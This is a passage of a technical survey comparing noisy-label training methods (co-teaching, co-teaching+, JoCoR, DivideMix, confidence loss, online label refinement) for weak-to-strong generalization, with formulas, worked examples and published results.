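The collapsed scores suggest that the method may have stopped selecting the harder classes altogether, which can happen when it ranks all classes together and keeps very few examples. The scores are close to 70% and 80%, which is what a network would score if it recognised seven or eight of the ten digits almost perfectly and never predicted the others. The accuracies alone cannot confirm this, but it is easy to check by recording how many examples of each label the method selects.

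The speed at which the keep rate fell mattered much less. Han and colleagues replaced T with T^c in the schedule and tried nine combinations of c and T_k. Depending on the combination, the keep rate took between 3 and 100 epochs to reach its final value, or did not quite reach it within the 200 epochs. Under pair flipping, eight of the nine combinations scored between 87.3% and 88.4%. The other scored 75.6%, although its keep rate fell at a medium pace. Someone who can get only a few true labels should therefore use them to estimate the error rate before tuning the schedule.

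Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, suggest a different schedule when the error rate is uncertain. The keep rate falls to 1 − τ by epoch T_k as before, then keeps falling slowly towards 1 − 2τ. With τ = 0.3, it falls to 70% and then towards 40%. This protects against an error-rate estimate that is somewhat too low, but it can leave too few examples to train on when many labels are wrong. With τ = 0.45 the keep rate would end at 10%, and with τ = 0.5 it would reach zero.

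### The two networks grow alike

Yu and colleagues found that when two networks trained on MNIST with co-teaching, the difference between their predicted probabilities shrank steadily. Each network trains on examples that the other already fits, so its predictions tend to become more like the other's. Once the two networks are nearly the same, co-teaching amounts to one network selecting its own training examples, with twice the computation.

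In *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) saw the same convergence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% pair flipping. Co-teaching still did better than two networks trained independently, so the exchange was useful before the networks converged. Across several noise settings, accuracy was highest when the two networks differed by a moderate amount. This does not prove that moderate disagreement causes high accuracy, because both change during training.

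### Co-teaching+: selecting among disagreements

Yu and colleagues tried to keep the two networks different by adding the Decoupling rule to co-teaching. In their method, co-teaching+, both networks predict the whole mini-batch and discard every example on which they agree. Each network then selects the remaining examples on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other network. On most datasets, the networks first warm up with ordinary co-teaching, which lasted 20 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

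On Tiny-ImageNet with 50% symmetric noise, co-teaching+ reached 41.2%, compared with 37.1% for co-teaching. With 45% pair flipping, it scored 26.5%, slightly less than co-teaching (27.4%) and hardly more than ordinary training (26.1%).

The method can run out of data. If two networks disagree on 10% of a batch of 128, only 13 examples remain, and a keep rate of 55% leaves about seven. In *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022) also point out that once both networks have learned the task, they agree on most correctly labelled examples, so wrong labels become more common among the disagreements.

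In a two-class task, if f and g disagree, exactly one of them matches the weak label. Network f has the lowest loss on the examples where it matches the label and g does not, so under this rule it passes those examples to g. Suppose that f has learned to treat sarcastic reviews as positive, as the supervisor does, while g still recognises them as negative. Co-teaching+ would then train g on those reviews with the wrong labels. This mechanism helps if most of the weak labels in the disagreement set are correct, but if the supervisor is systematically wrong, it could spread an error from the network that has learned it to the one that has not.

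### JoCoR: a penalty for disagreement

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, took the opposite approach. They argue that different models will agree on the correct label for most examples and are unlikely to agree on a wrong one. Their method, JoCoR, trains both networks on a joint loss:

joint loss = (1 − λ) × [CE₁ + CE₂] + λ × [KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)]

CE₁ and CE₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on the given label, and p₁ and p₂ are their predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of agreement between the networks relative to agreement with the label.

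In each mini-batch, JoCoR selects the examples with the lowest joint loss, and both networks update on that same selection. The keep rate follows the co-teaching schedule.

The value of λ affects which examples the method selects, as these three two-class examples show:

| Probability of the given label: network 1 | Network 2 | CE₁ + CE₂ | KL terms | Joint loss, λ = 0.5 | Joint loss, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
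| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

With λ = 0.5, the label to which both networks assign low probability has the highest joint loss, as it should. With λ = 0.95, the method would select that label before the one on which the networks disagree. Wei and colleagues still found that λ = 0.95 worked best of the four values they tried on MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, probably because the penalty soon makes the two networks' predictions similar on every example. The KL terms then become small, and the label losses determine the ranking again.

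On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, JoCoR ended at 85.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for co-teaching and 69.2% for ordinary training. With 50% noise, the figures were 79.4%, 71.3% and 42.7%. The advantage was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites with real label errors. There JoCoR reached 70.3% at its best checkpoint, co-teaching 69.2% and ordinary training 67.2%.

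To find out which part of the method matters, Wei and colleagues set λ to zero, which removed the penalty for disagreement between the networks but kept the joint selection of examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about the level of co-teaching, although label precision was still higher than co-teaching's. Most of JoCoR's accuracy gain therefore came from the penalty, which made the networks slower to memorize wrong labels.

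### Which remedy works better

Published comparisons of co-teaching+ and co-teaching conflict. Yu and colleagues found that co-teaching+ did better on CIFAR-10 in all three of their noise settings. Wei and colleagues found that it did worse in three of their four, including by 14 points with 50% symmetric noise. Wei and colleagues used a larger image network, so the result may depend on how easily the networks can fit the data and stop disagreeing.

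Liu and colleagues later ran the methods under the same conditions and reported each one's accuracy at its best checkpoint. Using the best checkpoint gives ordinary training the benefit of early stopping.

| Label noise on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 67.6% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 77.2% |
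| Symmetric, 80% | 35.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 23.2% |
| Pair flipping, 20% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% |
| Pair flipping, 45% | 50.8% | 56.1% | 56.4% | 48.6% |

Much of co-teaching's advantage disappears in this comparison. With 40% symmetric noise, it finished 24 points ahead of ordinary training, but its best checkpoint was only 4.5 points ahead. At 80% noise, ordinary training with early stopping beat all three methods.

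JoCoR was clearly the best method in the three settings with moderate noise, but it did worse than ordinary training under 45% pair flipping. When errors are this concentrated, two networks can easily agree on the same wrong answer, and a penalty for disagreement may reinforce the mistake. But on MNIST with the same kind of noise, JoCoR did slightly better than co-teaching, so the danger depends on the task as well as the pattern of errors.

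Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the exchange from co-teaching but adds a penalty of 1 ÷ d to the loss, where d is the distance between the two networks' weights. The penalty grows as the weights move closer together. Their full method reached 65.2% under 45% pair flipping, but it also corrects labels during training, so the gain may not come from the penalty. Distant weights also do not guarantee different predictions, because reordering the units inside a network changes its weights but not its output.

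### Labels that come from other models

Flipped labels do not imitate a weak supervisor's errors well. Zhang and colleagues tested co-teaching on labels produced by other models, in a system designed to protect private data. An ensemble of models trained on the private data votes on labels for public images, and the system adds random noise to the votes so that they reveal less about any individual. A student model then trains on the winning labels.

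On photographs of house numbers, co-teaching raised the student's accuracy from 80.5% to 86.1% when the privacy noise was high, but only from 91.7% to 92.8% when it was lower. Co-teaching+ lowered accuracy slightly in both cases, to 79.8% and 91.6%.

The two gains would differ in this way if peers mainly catch random errors, because more privacy noise causes more random errors. But the lower noise also left less room for improvement. The ensemble's own mistakes are more like a weak supervisor's than the errors caused by privacy noise are, and this experiment does not separate the two kinds.

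On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, varying the estimated error rate from 0.1 to 0.4 changed the accuracy of co-teaching by only about one point.

### Two copies of one pretrained model

In all the co-teaching experiments so far, the two networks differed because they started from different random weights. Two copies of a pretrained student start from the same weights. If they also use the same output layer and the same mini-batches, without dropout or any other randomness, they stay identical and select the same examples, so exchanging those examples has no effect.

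The copies may differ in dropout, the order of their warm-up data, or the random starting weights of a new output layer. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured how much copies still differ after fine-tuning. They took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned separate copies on tasks such as reading chest X-rays, and compared them with networks trained from random weights.

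The pretrained copies made more similar mistakes than copies trained from random weights. They had fewer examples that only one of the two copies misclassified, which are the examples where a peer can help. Their internal features were also more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of pretrained copies scored between 0.16 and 0.82 depending on the layer, while pairs trained from random weights never scored above 0.05.

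Copies of a language model may differ more from each other than copies of an image model. Neyshabur and colleagues found that their image copies ended up in the same basin, a region of the weights in which the loss stays low. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that copies of a pretrained language model can settle in a few separate basins, and that copies in different basins may generalize differently to unfamiliar data. Two copies of a strong student could therefore be useful peers, but using different random seeds does not guarantee it.

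Some direct evidence suggests that co-teaching can help pretrained copies. In *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks separately on Clothing1M, using a variant of dropout, and then continued with co-teaching. Accuracy rose from 73.1% for a single network to 74.9% for the two networks' combined predictions after co-teaching. On a dataset of easily confused animals, where the networks started from scratch, the same comparison showed a rise from 81.3% to 84.1%. Combining two networks' predictions often improves accuracy by itself, so part of the gain may not come from exchanging examples.

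### Peers from different model families

Using a different pretrained model as the peer should make the mistakes more varied, but perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and ten answer options for most questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

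After accounting for other differences between the models, being from the same company raised this agreement by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing a peer from another developer therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors, and the errors of two strong students are likely to overlap more than those of two mediocre ones.

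Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A strong student that judges weak labels by its own loss has much the same problem, since a wrong label gets a low loss when the student makes the same mistake.

More recent models also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between models must come from events that no forecaster could have predicted, but such events also contribute to the correlation between people.

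These studies measure the errors models make when answering questions directly, not the losses of students in training, so the effect on selection is an inference. A simple calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose 70% of the weak labels are correct, and each network accepts 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. A cautious rule, loosely similar to JoCoR's joint selection, keeps a label only if both networks accept it.

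| Rule | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network decides | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Both must accept, and they judge independently | 81% | 36% | 84% |
| Both must accept, but they accept the same wrong labels | 81% | 60% | 76% |

If the two networks' judgements are independent, adding the second network improves precision by six points. If the networks accept the same wrong labels but reject different correct ones, adding the second makes the selection slightly worse.

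### Making peers differ, and what it costs

The simplest option is to vary the randomness of fine-tuning, for example the output layer's initialization, the data order and the dropout. This takes no compute beyond training the second copy, but the results of Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the copies will remain similar. Training several copies and choosing the two that differ most would help if they settle in different basins. The choice should depend on how differently the copies treat wrong weak labels, since they can also differ just by making random mistakes.

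Each copy could instead warm up on its own half of the weak labels, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest. This should help with errors that a student memorizes one at a time, because neither copy has trained on the other's half. However, a supervisor that mislabels every sarcastic review will do so in both halves, so both copies can learn the same rule. Each copy also has less data to learn the task from.

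A peer from a different model family has different pretraining. The two models can have different vocabularies and architectures because they exchange only the identities of the selected examples. But if the peer is much less capable than the student, it may select worse examples than the student would.

A penalty on the distance d between weights, like the one Liu and colleagues used, can't be applied unchanged to identical copies, because d starts at zero and 1 ÷ d is undefined. Either the copies need slightly different starting weights, or the formula needs a small constant added to d.

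Memory is often the main obstacle. Full fine-tuning with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For a student with four billion parameters, this gives the following rough estimates, which leave out the memory for activations:

| Arrangement | Approximate memory |
|---|---|
| One student, full fine-tuning | 64 GB |
| Two students in memory together | 128 GB |
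| Two students that take turns | 64 GB |
| One frozen model with two sets of LoRA weights | 9 GB |

Students that take turns can store their selections on disk and exchange them every few hundred updates instead of at every mini-batch. This saves memory, but each student then trains on a selection that is slightly out of date. The LoRA estimate assumes that each set of added weights is 1% of the model's size. LoRA uses by far the least memory, but the students share every pretrained weight, so they probably differ less than in the other arrangements.

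Most of these arrangements roughly double the computation, because each network has to process the whole mini-batch to rank it. Backpropagation usually takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions. If each network ranks the full batch and then runs a separate training pass on only the selected 55%, the two together use about 1.8 times the computation of ordinary training. After training, the user can keep just one of the networks.

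A short trial can show whether a second network is worth training. After a brief warm-up of both networks, the trial uses a sample with true labels to find the wrong weak labels to which one network gives a low loss. If the other network also gives a low loss to nearly all of them, exchanging examples will correct few of these errors.

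## Relabelling rejected examples instead of discarding them

Small-loss selection drops some correct labels along with the wrong ones, especially on hard examples. An alternative is to keep the rejected inputs and replace their labels with the student's own answers. This keeps the hard examples in the training set, but the student then trains on any wrong answers it gave.

### What strict filtering removes

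Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured the drawbacks of filtering on mathematics problems. The weak supervisor generated ten step-by-step solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the weak label, and the share of solutions with that answer became the label's confidence. If seven of the ten solutions give 12 as the final answer, the label is 12 and the confidence is 70%. Shi and colleagues then kept only the problems whose confidence passed a threshold.

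Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate but the remaining problems easier. On MATH, a dataset of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 without a filter to 2.66 with the strictest one. Counting and probability also fell from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%. The student's accuracy improved at first as the threshold rose, then got worse.

This filter uses the supervisor's consistency, while small-loss selection uses the student's loss. Both tend to reject hard problems, so small-loss selection probably has a similar drawback. A higher threshold also leaves fewer problems to train on, which may explain part of the decline. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a set of the same size and difficulty.

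### Letting the student answer the discarded problems

Shi and colleagues recover the discarded problems in a second stage:

1. Fine-tune the strong model on the problems that passed the filter.
2. Have this student write several solutions to each discarded problem.
3. Keep the problems on which its answers are consistent enough, and use its most common answer as the new label.
4. Add these problems to the first set, and fine-tune the original strong model on the combined data.

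The second stage relies on the student being better than its supervisor by the end of the first stage, so that it can solve some problems the supervisor answered inconsistently.

The next table shows accuracy on 5,000 MATH test problems for a DeepSeek student with 67 billion parameters and a supervisor with 7 billion. The second-stage threshold is 40% in every row.

| First-stage threshold | After filtering | After adding the student's answers |
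|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| 40% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 20.5% |

Stricter filtering lowered the student's accuracy, and the second stage helped most where the first had discarded the most.

The student's answers also needed filtering. In tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, adding only the consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points at four first-stage thresholds. Adding all the answers lowered accuracy at three of those thresholds and made no difference at the fourth.

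The largest gains in PGR came from Llama 3 on GSM8K. The 8-billion-parameter supervisor scored 74.80%. The 70-billion-parameter student scored 80.36% when trained on the dataset's own solutions, and that score is the ceiling.

| Training data | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 75.20% | 7% |
| Filtered weak labels | 80.28% | 99% |
| Filtered weak labels and the student's answers | 81.50% | 121% |

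PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is the score of one training run, and another run can beat it. Here the final student gained 6.70 points over its supervisor, while the ceiling model gained 5.56. The student may have done better because solutions written by a language model are easier for it to learn from than the dataset's own. The difference could also be chance, since it amounts to only 15 of the 1,319 test problems, about one standard error.

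The table shows the best result from several thresholds at each stage. The 99% comes from a run with a first-stage threshold of 70%, but the 121% comes from a run with a first-stage threshold of 60%. With the first-stage threshold fixed at 70%, the second stage raised PGR from 99% to 115%.

Repeating the process brought smaller gains. The DeepSeek student's best accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.4% with all the weak labels to 71.1% after filtering, 72.9% after the second stage and 73.8% after a third.

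### DivideMix, step by step

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, relabel rejected examples throughout training. They borrow from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. DivideMix removes the labels it considers wrong and treats those examples as unlabelled. The method was designed for image classifiers and works as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** Train two networks, with different starting weights, on all the examples. This took 10 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 30 for CIFAR-100.
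2. **Model the losses.** Compute each network's loss on every example and fit a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to those losses.
3. **Estimate which labels are clean.** For each example, calculate the probability w that its loss belongs to the curve with the lower mean.
4. **Divide the data.** Keep the label if w is at least 0.5. Otherwise, remove the label but keep the image. As in co-teaching, each network trains on the division made by its peer.
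5. **Refine the kept labels.** Blend each one with the network's own prediction.
6. **Guess the missing labels.** Average the predictions of both networks.
7. **Mix and train.** Blend pairs of examples and update the network on the results.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat every epoch.

The clean probability in step 3 comes from Bayes' rule. Let π₁ and π₂ be the shares of examples that the mixture assigns to the low-loss and high-loss curves, and let N₁(ℓ) and N₂(ℓ) be the heights of those curves at loss ℓ:

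w = π₁N₁(ℓ) ÷ (π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ))

Suppose the low-loss curve has a share of 0.7, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the high-loss curve has a share of 0.3, a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At a loss of 0.4, the curves have heights of 0.540 and 0.270. Multiplying each height by its curve's share gives 0.378 and 0.081, so the clean probability is 0.378 ÷ (0.378 + 0.081) = 0.82. The probability is 0.98 at a loss of 0.3 and 0.14 at a loss of 0.5. The method would therefore keep labels with a loss of up to about 0.45.

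The mixture sets the keep rate, so the user does not have to estimate the error rate first. But w is only the probability that an example belongs to the low-loss group. If the network has learned one of its supervisor's errors, the wrong label has a low loss and therefore a high w, which makes it look clean.

In step 5, the refined label is:

refined label = w × given label + (1 − w) × network's prediction

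If a review is labelled "positive" with w = 0.82 and the network gives it a 0.3 probability of being positive, the refined label is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.87 for "positive". DivideMix then sharpens the label by squaring the class probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, which gives 0.98. A kept label always has a weight of at least 0.5, so refinement can soften it but not reverse it.

Only the guesses in step 6 can reverse a label. If the method rejects a "positive" label and the two networks give "positive" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, their average is 0.35. Sharpening lowers this to 0.22, so the new label is mostly "negative".

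Step 7 uses MixMatch, an earlier semi-supervised method. MixMatch blends pairs of examples, such as 80% of a dog photograph with 20% of a cat photograph, and trains the network to predict their labels in the same proportions. The loss is cross-entropy when the larger part of the blend comes from an example that kept its label, and squared error when it comes from one with a guessed label. Squared error is bounded, so a badly wrong guess has less effect on training. A further term penalizes the network for predicting one class too often, which assumes that all classes are equally common.

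Blending does not transfer directly to language models, because words cannot be averaged like pixels. A text implementation would have to blend the model's internal representations or skip this step. Li and colleagues left language tasks to future work.

### DivideMix's results on image data

DivideMix outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin when many labels were wrong. The table gives accuracy at the best epoch. Mixup blends pairs of examples without relabelling any.

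| Labels replaced at random | Ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | Co-teaching+, CIFAR-10 | Mixup, CIFAR-10 | DivideMix, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training, CIFAR-100 | DivideMix, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 62.0% | 77.3% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 94.6% | 46.7% | 74.6% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 67.4% | 71.6% | 93.2% | 19.9% | 60.2% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 52.2% | 76.0% | 10.1% | 31.5% |

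Mixup alone was almost as accurate as DivideMix when 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced, but far less accurate when 80% were. The replacement labels were chosen at random from all the classes, including the true one, so replacing 80% made 72% of all labels wrong. Within each class, the correct label was still more than three times as common as any particular wrong one, which makes these errors much easier to handle than a weak supervisor's repeated errors.

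The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, the shopping photographs with real label errors. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet, DivideMix reached 74.8%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training and 73.5% for the best earlier method. Chen and colleagues later reached 74.9% by co-teaching pretrained networks, so relabelling may not be necessary to reach this level.

On Clothing1M, Li and colleagues also set the weight of the squared-error loss on guessed labels to zero, so the guesses affected training only as the smaller part of a blend. They did the same in two of the CIFAR-10 tests, one with 20% of the labels replaced at random and one with 40% asymmetric noise, which swaps labels between similar classes such as cats and dogs.

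To find out which parts of the method matter, Li and colleagues removed them in turn:

| Version | CIFAR-10, 80% random | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.2% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| Trained with two networks, tested with one | 93.0% | 92.7% | 29.9% |
| One network throughout | 92.6% | 91.9% | 27.7% |
| No label refinement | 93.0% | 87.7% | 26.9% |
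| One network with the original MixMatch | 89.7% | 86.5% | 25.0% |

Training with a second network added less than a point on CIFAR-10 when a single network made the test predictions. Label refinement made the biggest difference under asymmetric noise, where it added 5.7 points. None of these versions discards the rejected images, so the comparison does not show how much relabelling them adds.

### When the two groups of losses overlap

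The mixture model is only useful if correct and wrong labels have different losses. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the networks quickly learned the wrong labels during warm-up and became overconfident. After ten epochs most losses were close to zero, and the mixture model could not separate correct labels from wrong ones.

Li and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the entropy of the network's predictions from the warm-up loss. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all classes are equally likely, so this change penalises overconfident predictions. With two classes, the combined loss on a single example is lowest when the given label has a probability of about 0.78. Training therefore no longer pushes probabilities towards 1, and the losses spread out enough for the mixture to work.

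Lowering the student's confidence may not help with a weak supervisor's systematic errors. If the student has learned to label every sarcastic review positive, lowering its confidence raises the loss on both wrong and correct labels.

A two-curve mixture also splits the examples into two groups whether or not the groups correspond to correct and wrong labels. If the loss mainly reflects difficulty, the groups may be easy and hard examples. If the two curves are identical, w is the same for every example and equals the low-loss curve's share. With a share of 0.7, the method would then keep every label.

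The opposite problem can occur when the low-loss curve is very narrow. Suppose it has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while the other curve has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With the same shares as before, an example with a loss of 0.05 has a clean probability of 0.99, but one with a loss of zero has a probability below 0.001, because zero is five standard deviations from the narrow curve's mean and one and a half from the wide curve's. An implementation can avoid this by treating every example with a loss below the lower mean as clean.

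### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues developed a simpler kind of relabelling for weak-to-strong training. Their auxiliary confidence loss rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, hardened prediction)

CE is cross-entropy. The hardened prediction is the student's own prediction rounded to a definite answer of 0 or 1, and α sets how much weight it gets. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the same loss can be written with a single blended label:

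target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction

The blended label resembles a refined label in DivideMix, except that α is the same for every example, whereas DivideMix weights each label according to its loss.

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, while a large student predicts "negative" throughout:

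| Training completed | α | Target probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 20% onwards | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The student's prediction outweighs the weak label after about 8% of training. At its full weight of 0.75, the prediction can override even a weak label assigned with 100% confidence.

A student that learns from its own predictions could end up predicting the same class for everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples counted as positive, rather than fixing it at a probability of 0.5. This suits their balanced two-class tasks, but unbalanced data would need a different share of positives, estimated from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues consider the procedure practical only for tasks with few classes.

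With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of its supervisor's errors, and its accuracy dropped less toward the end of training. When the gap between the models was large, stopping at the best checkpoint added about 5 points to PGR with the confidence loss, compared with about 15 under plain fine-tuning.

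The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, including some where larger models did worse even with true labels. A student that copies its supervisor has little basis for correcting the weak labels. When every prompt stated the supervisor's answer, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

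*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later found less benefit with smaller models. Students from the GPT-2 family improved only slightly on a dataset about harmless chatbot replies. That test used an α of just 0.2 because the confidence term was unstable with small batches.

### Replacing answers as a model learns to reason

A method from 2026 relabels problems during reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the label. A wrong label therefore reinforces a wrong answer only if the model sometimes produces that answer.

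Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it cannot. The model learns the wrong answer from an active label, much as it would from an imitable error. When the label is inactive, none of the model's attempts earns a reward, so they are wasted.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics problems with half of the labels wrong. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's most common answer to each problem rose at a similar rate whether the label was correct or wrong, apparently because learning from the correct labels also improved its answers to the wrongly labelled problems. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind.

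Online label refinement uses this early period to replace labels. The model attempts each problem eight times per epoch, and the method records the most common answer and its share of the attempts. After five epochs, that answer replaces the label if it meets two conditions:

- The share has risen by more than 0.05 per epoch on average, measured as the slope of a straight line through all the epochs so far.
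- The current answer is also the one that has most often been the most common in earlier epochs.

Suppose a problem has the label 12, but the model's most common answer is 15 in each of the first six epochs, with shares of 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.625. The slope of these shares is 0.068, so the method replaces 12 with 15. If either condition fails at a later check, the method restores the original label.

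The slope condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on. A share that rises evenly from 0.25 to 1 over 20 epochs has a slope of only 0.04, so the label would stay at 12. The method also misses cases where the model always answers 15 from the start, because the slope is zero. Missing these cases does little harm, since the label 12 never earns a reward.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 24.8% before training.

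| Wrong labels | Inactive: original labels | Inactive: with refinement | Active: original labels | Active: with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With half of the labels wrong, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. Dropping either condition lowered this by about 20 points. In the same setting, small-loss selection scored only 18.1% with active labels. In this kind of training, a low loss often means the attempts were all correct or all wrong, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

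The gain with active labels depends heavily on the slope threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, refinement raised accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%, but accuracy was only 35.4% at 0.025 and 36.8% at 0.075. With inactive labels, all six thresholds that Yang and colleagues tried improved accuracy, though 0.05 was again the best by several points.

They also prove that the correct answer tends to gain on the wrong label early in training, provided that the share of wrong labels is below a critical value:

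critical share = γG_c ÷ (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much learning from a correct label on one problem helps with others. If the two signals are equally strong and γ is 0.5, the critical share of wrong labels is 1/3. Replacing 40% of the wrong labels with correct answers would raise it to (1/3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.56.

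The proof assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong label. This assumption fails when a student shares a misconception with its supervisor, and repeated attempts could then make the wrong answer more common. The experiments do not test this case well, because the active labels were wrong answers that the student had produced. A separate supervisor's errors may follow a pattern across many problems.

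### When a confident student overwrites correct labels

Overwriting a correct label is worse than discarding the example, because it adds a wrong label to the training set instead of only making the set one example smaller.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 two-class labels are correct. In both rows below, the student rejects 70 correct labels, but it rejects many more wrong ones in the first row. Relabelling switches every rejected label to the other class.

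| Wrong labels rejected | Correct after discarding | Correct after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 300 | 630 of 750 (84%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |
| 30 of 300 | 630 of 900 (70%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

In the first row, relabelling makes the labels slightly less accurate than discarding does, but it keeps all 1,000 examples, including the hard ones. In the second row, discarding leaves label precision unchanged at 70%, while relabelling lowers it to 66%. With two classes, relabelling improves the labels only if more than half of the rejected labels were wrong.

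The comparison also explains why relabelling is riskier when the supervisor is accurate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 labels are correct. A student that rejects 5% of the correct labels would overwrite 47 or 48 of them, and even if it fixed 80% of the wrong labels, it would correct only 40.

A wrong replacement label is hard to detect later, because training on it lowers its loss. Storing the original weak labels and recomputing the replacements from them is therefore worthwhile. DivideMix and online label refinement both do this, so a bad replacement can disappear when the student's predictions change. In the two-stage method, a wrong answer stays in the final training set if the student gives it consistently.

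In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) found that the auxiliary confidence loss can do harm. They used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B on three question-answering datasets. The table gives PGR, with their method in the last column.

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
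| CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the supervisor scored 64.9% and the student scored 65.9% after plain fine-tuning. The student's predictions were hardly better than the weak labels, and reinforcing them lowered its accuracy to 62.2%. With a supervisor that scored 78.9%, the confidence loss raised PGR on the same dataset from 18% to 33%.

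Their alternative trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. This requires true labels, but they can come from other datasets. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise the weak label stays, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar examples. With the better supervisor, the full method had a PGR of 45% on CosmosQA. Without the prediction of what the student knows, PGR was 21%, the same as for plain fine-tuning.

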